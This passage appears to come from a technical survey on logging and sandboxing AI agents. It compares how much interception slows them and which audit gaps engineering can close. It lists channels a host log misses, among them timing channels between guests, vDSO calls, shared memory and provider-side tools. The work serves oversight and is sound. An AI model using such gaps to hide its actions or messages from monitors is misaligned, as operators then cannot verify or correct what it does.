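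In principle, an operator could save every input to a program and run it again under closer observation. The log would have to include the contents of every file and network reply, and the second run would have to reproduce the timing of threads and other events that affect the result. This takes a lot of storage and computation, and it covers only the programs in the guest, so it can't reproduce the computations of a model that runs on a provider's servers.

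A log of system calls doesn't record an agent's reasoning, but for many rules this doesn't matter. Brooker (2026) argues that it is hard to limit what an agent can think, while a layer around the agent can enforce exact limits on what it does. If that layer allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price, the operator can calculate the largest possible loss without knowing how the agent reached its decisions. But a rule against using customers' ages to set prices concerns the computation itself. If the agent may read the ages for another purpose, the log can't show whether it followed the rule.

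A log of system calls misses a few operations that resemble system calls but run entirely in the process. Linux gives each process a small library, the vDSO, with functions for tasks such as reading the clock. According to Linux man-pages' *vdso(7)*, calls to these functions don't appear in the output of the tracing tool `strace`, and seccomp filters can't detect them. An audit of file and network access loses little, because these functions don't open files or connections.

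Information can also pass through timing. Two guests on the same processor share some of its components, so heavy activity in one can slow down the other. No request passes between them, so the log contains nothing about the exchange. A guest can also encode information in the timing of permitted requests. The log then contains each request and perhaps its time, but nothing that identifies the pattern as a message. *Airlock* lists shared resources, performance counters and effects inside the processor among the channels it doesn't eliminate.

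Giving each guest its own machine removes many of these channels but leaves hardware idle. Sending requests at regular intervals hides some of the timing, but it slows the agent down. New hardware can close particular channels. For example, current Arm interrupt controllers let the host observe that a signal is passing between Airlock's two machines. Airlock's designers expect the next version, GICv5, to hide this. None of these measures rules out other channels.

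### Which gaps can engineering close?

Engineering can close a gap if some component under the operator's control handles the operation and could record it. If different actions produce exactly the same requests at the boundary, the gap is inherent to that boundary. Zhao's argument about the unlogged email then applies to the host layer too. The auditor can't distinguish the actions by any analysis of the host's log and needs a record from somewhere else.

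| Gap | Affected position | Remedy | Can engineering close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| io_uring requests | Recorders that intercept individual system calls in a shared kernel | Refuse io_uring, or record at the kernel's security checks | Yes |
| Cached reads and delayed writes | File devices outside a virtual machine, including Airlock's | Turn off caching | Yes, with slower file access |
| Direct grants | Strands Box's history; OpenShell's supervisor for files | Send the access through a component that logs it | Yes, with more trusted code |
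| Tool servers and harnesses on the host | Any host layer that covers only the guest | Record their system calls too | Yes |
| Changes made through shared folders | A log of one guest | Combine the logs, or make the folders read-only | Yes |
| Encrypted web requests | Any host layer that only relays connections | Decrypting proxy | Mostly, with a loss of privacy |
| Use of mapped files and shared memory | All system-call recorders | Record each mapping and assume that the program used it | Partly: possible access is visible, actual use is not |
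| Tools on the model provider's servers | All | Disable them and run replacements in the guest | Only by moving the tool |
| Later actions of a permitted service | All | Narrower permissions and the service's own log | No |
| Computation without requests | All | Limit its possible effects; rerun programs from saved inputs | No |
| Timing channels | All | Separate hardware, regular timing | No, only reduce them |

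## How much does interception and logging slow an agent down?

Turning off caching closes a gap in the log but makes the guest slower. Interception and logging also take time. In the tests below that used real AI agents, whole tasks took at most about a tenth longer on average. The agents' commands slowed down more than that, but this had less effect on whole tasks because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

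### A cost model

The time that a host layer adds to a task is roughly:

`added time = n_1 × c_1 + n_2 × c_2 + ... + w`

Here `n_1` is the number of intercepted calls of one type, `c_1` is the extra time each call takes, and `w` is the time the program spends waiting for records to reach storage.

In *SysComb*, Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) measured how much time several mechanisms add to each call. Their test call was `getpid`, which returns the caller's process number. The kernel does almost no work for this call, so nearly all the extra time comes from the interception. Without interception, the call took 166 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on average.

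| Mechanism | Time per call | Added by a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| ptrace | 11,931 ns | 11.8 s |
| seccomp user notification | 5,167 ns | 5.0 s |
| Syscall User Dispatch | 2,658 ns | 2.5 s |
| eBPF program at a kernel tracepoint | 297 ns | 0.13 s |
| seccomp filter | 217 ns | 0.05 s |
| Library loaded into the program | 200 ns | 0.03 s |

ptrace and user notification are slow because the kernel has to wake another process and then switch back. An eBPF program or a seccomp filter runs in the kernel without a switch.

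Intercepting fewer calls saves a lot of time. Suppose a seccomp filter lets nine in ten of the million calls proceed and stops only the rest for a ptrace tracer. Ptrace then adds about 1.2 seconds, and the filter adds 0.05 seconds. A host layer that intercepts `openat` and `connect` but not `read` and `write` can therefore use a slow mechanism without slowing the agent much.

The library is fastest, but a hostile program can bypass it. *ASC-Hook* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the instructions that programs on Arm processors use to make system calls. This slowed programs that make many calls by only 3.7% on average, but a hostile program can bypass this method too.

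The table understates the overhead of producing a useful audit record, because SysComb's eBPF program tracks only which system calls a program has used. It doesn't copy file names or send records to storage.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) reports how many system calls were made in 100 runs of a Python program that loads two large data-analysis libraries. In Daytona, a sandbox that uses ordinary containers, the runs made 908,163 calls, or about 9,100 each. By the figures above, intercepting every call would add about 107 milliseconds per run with ptrace, 45 with user notification and 1 with eBPF. A person would hardly notice any of these delays once, but they may add up in a test suite that starts hundreds of such programs.

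A host layer outside a virtual machine also handles far fewer system calls, though each can take longer. In E2B, a sandbox that uses microVMs, the same Python program caused only about 170 system calls on the host per run, because the guest's kernel handled the program's own calls.

### Recording in the kernel

Real programs do other work between calls, so the relative slowdown is smaller than for `getpid`. Rossi and colleagues tested nine server programs with SysComb recording their calls. The 90th-percentile response time rose by between 1.5% (the database PostgreSQL) and 10.4% (the web server Lighttpd).

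A plain seccomp filter added 9.9% to Lighttpd's response time but only 0.1% to that of Nginx, another web server. Rossi and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so some of this difference may be random variation. They also didn't test the servers under ptrace or user notification, so the results are little evidence of the slowdown from a host layer that has to wake a separate process.

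Houssel and colleagues measured how much processor time eBPF programs add to workloads in Docker containers. Each workload repeated one kind of event 50,000 times, and they averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Workload | eBPF programs at the start of each system call | eBPF programs at the kernel's security checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting web connections | 0.8–1.7% | 0.9% |
| Creating files of 512 KB | 8.1–9.1% | 7.3% |
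| Starting processes | 1.2–1.3% | 1.1% |

The first column gives the range for three types of eBPF program, not counting the second program that discards refused operations. The programs in the last column run only after the other security checks have allowed the operation, so they need no second program. This makes them a good choice for auditing unless the operator also needs a record of refused attempts.

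Creating files adds several times more overhead than the other two events, so an agent that unpacks a large package will probably slow down more than one that calls a few web services.

### A supervisor that does the work itself

A supervisor that performs operations for the guest adds more time than one that only observes. Wang and Zheng measured the delay in Sandlock with a program that sent 256 bytes and waited for a 256-byte reply. The median round trip took 20 microseconds without Sandlock and 55 when Sandlock's supervisor handled each message. The slowest 1% took at least 33 microseconds without Sandlock and at least 114 with it.

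An extra 35 microseconds is negligible in a model call that takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, as Wang and Zheng point out. With the same delay on each message, a test suite that exchanges 100,000 small messages with a local database would take 3.5 seconds longer.

Sandlock did much better in its other network test, where the database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. But this test is a poor measure of how much logging slows an agent down, because the supervisor handled only the call that assigned Redis its port. The write requests stayed in the kernel, so the supervisor could not have logged them.

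Starting a sandbox also takes time. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command. Running the same command in a new Docker container took roughly a quarter of a second in total, about 44 times as long as with Sandlock. For an agent that runs 30 commands a minute, that adds up to 0.15 seconds per minute with Sandlock and nearly 8 seconds with a new container for each command. An operator can avoid most of the container delay by keeping one container open for the whole task.

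### gVisor: interception, files and network

gVisor runs a program's ordinary instructions directly on the processor, so calculations take no longer than usual. gVisor's *Performance Guide* divides the remaining costs into structural ones, which follow from the design, and implementation costs, which better code could reduce. Interception is mainly a structural cost. The network stack's costs are mostly a matter of implementation, and file access has both kinds.

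The most detailed published measurements are old. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) timed a simple system call in several configurations. The call took 0.22 microseconds on plain Linux and 0.29 microseconds in an ordinary container.

| What handles the call in gVisor | With KVM | With ptrace |
|---|---|---|
| The Sentry alone | 0.63 µs | 9.23 µs |
| The Sentry, with a call to the host's kernel | 5.96 µs | 9.71 µs |
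| The Sentry, with help from the Gofer | 45.5 µs | 51.1 µs |

**Interception.** gVisor has since replaced ptrace with Systrap, which speeds up interception in two ways (Bogomolov, 2023, *Releasing Systrap*). First, the handler for the seccomp filter's signal writes each request into memory that the program shares with the Sentry. This change alone made interception faster than it was with ptrace.

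The second improvement avoids the signal. On x86 processors, a program usually makes a system call with two instructions, one that loads the call's number (5 bytes) and one that enters the kernel (2 bytes). After the first call from a given place in the program, gVisor can replace these instructions with a jump that fits exactly into their 7 bytes and leads to code that writes the request directly. Later calls from that place need neither the filter nor the signal. This improvement was not available on Arm processors when Systrap came out.

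Systrap matters most for programs that make many system calls. Bogomolov's tests included compilation, which constantly opens and reads files, and Redis, which uses the network heavily. They also included video conversion, which makes few calls and so has little to gain.

Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file took 2.4 microseconds in an ordinary container, 28.4 in a temporary file system inside the Sentry, and 518 when the file was on the host. The last figure, a 216-fold slowdown, is out of date because the Sentry then had to send the Gofer a request to open each host file. It can now use descriptors that the Gofer has already supplied.

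Even at the old figure, a small task would take little extra time. Opening 200 library files would have taken a tenth of a second longer, but a large compilation that opens files 100,000 times would have taken 52 seconds longer.

Loading Python libraries from the host usually took two to four times as long as in an ordinary container. Loading them from the Sentry's own file system was 40 to 70% faster than from the host. Keeping the libraries in the Sentry's file system works for an auditor who uses the Sentry's trace points, but not for one who has only the host's record.

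**Network.** With KVM, a 1 GB download ran at about a third of normal speed, and a 1 MB download ran at close to normal speed. gVisor's developers have worked on the network stack since then, so these ratios are probably out of date too.

Most of the tests in gVisor's official performance guide used ptrace, so the guide does not settle how much gVisor slows an agent down. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (August 2026), Jim Junior asked gVisor's developers why gVisor was five to six times *faster* than an ordinary container in a test of random reads and writes. Zach Koopmans, a gVisor maintainer, replied that something must be wrong with the test, and that the guide was about six years old, predated Systrap and "needs a refresh".

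*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes the security of nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company, gives newer figures from an actual deployment. It reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads, but does not explain how these figures were measured. They are plausible, but an operator should test them before planning around them.

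None of these measurements covers gVisor's trace points. An operator who wants to know how much the logging itself slows an agent down has to run the same commands in gVisor with and without a trace session.

### Airlock on a development board

Airlock's designers compared it with OpenShell on 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a set of test tasks for agents. Four made heavy use of the disk, four of memory and computation, and four of the network. The agent OpenClaw, using GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's service, did each task six times in each configuration.

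The comparison counts only time spent on the agent's own machine, which *Airlock* calls system time. This time includes shell commands, file access and the harness's processing, but not model calls or remote tools such as web search.

| Tasks | System time with OpenShell | System time with Airlock | Change | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 15.3 s | 16.5 s | +8% | −4% |
| Memory and computation | 14.7 s | 19.6 s | +33% | +11% |
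| Network | 16.5 s | 25.9 s | +57% | +9% |
| All | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% | +7% |

The disk tasks only appeared faster with Airlock because the model happened to need fewer steps in those runs, an average of 7.7 compared with 8.7. In the network tasks it needed more, 13.3 compared with 11.2, which explains part of the 57% increase. Per step, system time rose by 32% for the network tasks and 28% overall.

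These results exclude Airlock's ledger. With the ledger on, the average task took 95.0 seconds instead of 91.4, a further 4%. Nearly all of the added time came from new HTTPS connections, each of which was delayed by an average of 259 milliseconds while the outside ledger stored its record. The average task opened 14.6 of these connections, mostly to call the model, which added 3.8 seconds in total. A harness that kept one connection to the model open would avoid most of that delay, but the ledger would contain fewer records of when the agent contacted the model.

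Recording file requests took almost no time. Queuing each record took 0.7 to 1.3 microseconds. In one run, recording 236,000 file requests took 0.16 seconds.

There are several reasons to treat the percentages as estimates:

- The tests ran on a small development board that emulated Arm's confidential computing features in software. Airlock's designers expect real hardware to be faster, because on the board every signal from the disk or network card makes a detour through the host.
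- OpenShell already intercepts the agent's connections, and it also ran in an emulated confidential virtual machine. The 33% is therefore the cost of moving from OpenShell to Airlock, and the full cost compared with an unmonitored agent would be higher.
- OpenShell had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory for everything. Airlock had the same total, but the agent's machine got only two of the processors and 2 GB. Some of the slowdown may come from this division.
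- Nobody checked whether the agent's answers were correct, so some of the shorter runs may have been failures.

In separate measurements of the file device, speed depended on the kind of access. Reads from the guest's cache stayed within 1% of normal speed, and direct 4 KB writes took 14% longer. Small writes that have to reach the disk before the program continues slowed the most, by a factor of 2.5. Databases make such writes to avoid losing data in a power failure, so tests that use a real database could slow down noticeably.

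The other slow case is bulk transfer between the two virtual machines. Throughput was 51 to 70% lower than between two processes in one machine, and a round trip with a 256 KB message took 375 microseconds instead of 172. Very short messages were slightly faster than normal. Even the slowest transfer reached 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card can carry, so the card would probably limit the speed of a large download, although relaying the data also uses processor time.

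### AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight with the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without. Bao and colleagues later compared AgentSight with their own AgentLoupe on similar tasks, with five runs in each configuration. The table shows how much longer the tasks took with a monitor than without one.

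| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Bao and colleagues also timed the compilation with AgentLoupe's label spreading turned off. It took 22.97 seconds, compared with 24.78 with label spreading and 23.00 without any monitor, so spreading the labels seems to account for AgentLoupe's whole slowdown in that task. AgentLoupe added about five seconds to each of the other two tasks, which was a smaller percentage because those tasks took longer.

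These differences are small compared with the variation between an agent's runs. The *AgentCgroup* study found that one run of a task can take nearly twice as long as another. AgentSight added 1.1 seconds to the code-writing task in its developers' test, and a single extra model call could easily take longer than that. Neither paper reports how much its runs varied. The results are good evidence that the monitors don't double an agent's running time, but they are too noisy to show whether AgentSight or AgentLoupe slows a particular task less.

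Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the model. Their workload for Agent-Warden started a process, ran a command, read and wrote a file, and renamed it, repeating this fixed cycle 1,000 times. They took 90 measurements on each of two machines and tested both of Agent-Warden's methods for storing marks.

On the Arm machine, each method clearly slowed the workload, by 3.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. On the x86 machine, the slowdowns were 0.2% and 1.1%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 points, so they could be zero.

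Agent-Warden's percentages are similar to AgentSight's, but they are a share of purely local work, while AgentSight's are a share of tasks that include waiting for the model. Agent-Warden would therefore add a smaller percentage in a real task, and it also records less than AgentSight.

The best way to compare recorders is probably to save the commands from a real agent session and rerun them under each recorder. This removes the model's variation but keeps a realistic mix of work.

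### When waiting for the model hides the cost

The slowdown of a whole task is roughly the slowdown of its local work multiplied by the share of time that work takes. In Airlock's tests, local work took 15.5 of 85.7 seconds, or 18%, and became 33% slower. That works out to a total slowdown of 6%, close to the measured 7%. Model calls took 77% of the time with OpenShell, and Airlock doesn't slow the model down.

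A recorder can also put off some of its work until the agent is waiting for the model. If the kernel puts events in a buffer, another program can write them to disk then, as long as the buffer doesn't fill up first.

The same overhead lengthens a task by a larger percentage when the model is faster. If the model in Airlock's tests had been ten times faster, the average task with OpenShell would have taken about 26 seconds. Airlock's extra 5.2 seconds of system time would have made it 20% longer, and the ledger's 3.8 seconds would have raised the increase to 34%.

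Waiting for the model hides little of the overhead during compilation and package installation, when a single command can create thousands of files and processes and run for minutes without a model call. A coding agent also usually can't ask the model what to do next until the tests finish, so slower file access delays it. Maiti argues that slower file access under gVisor doesn't matter because reading files is not part of the model's work, which is true of an agent that mostly calls web services.

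**Many agents on one machine** can use the processor time that a single agent would leave idle while waiting. If the 15.5 seconds of local work in Airlock's average task kept one processor fully busy, five or six agents would be enough to keep it busy all the time. With more agents than that, 33% more local work would mean about a quarter fewer finished tasks per hour, however slow the model was. Memory can run out first, because each agent under Airlock needs a second virtual machine, which had 1 GB in the tests.

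Agents running in parallel also have to share the recorder's capacity. The published tests of AgentSight and AgentLoupe timed one agent session at a time, so they don't show how much either would slow down a server running 50 agents.

### Storage and analysis

A log that includes every call can take up a lot of storage. If each record takes 100 bytes, recording the entry and exit of each of the Python program's 9,100 calls would take 1.8 MB per run. An agent that ran the program 500 times a day would produce 0.9 GB of logs daily.

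Airlock sends its outside ledger an entry of at most 8 KiB every two seconds for each agent, which adds up to no more than about 14 MiB an hour. It also sends an extra entry for each new HTTPS connection. The complete records on the Airlock machine can take more space.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe each use a second language model to analyze traces, which takes time and money for every trace. Zheng and colleagues reduce the delay by running this analysis in the background, and merging related events reduces the amount of text the model has to process. But neither paper reports how long the analysis took or what it cost. An operator who reviewed every task this way might well pay more for the second model than for the extra processor time.
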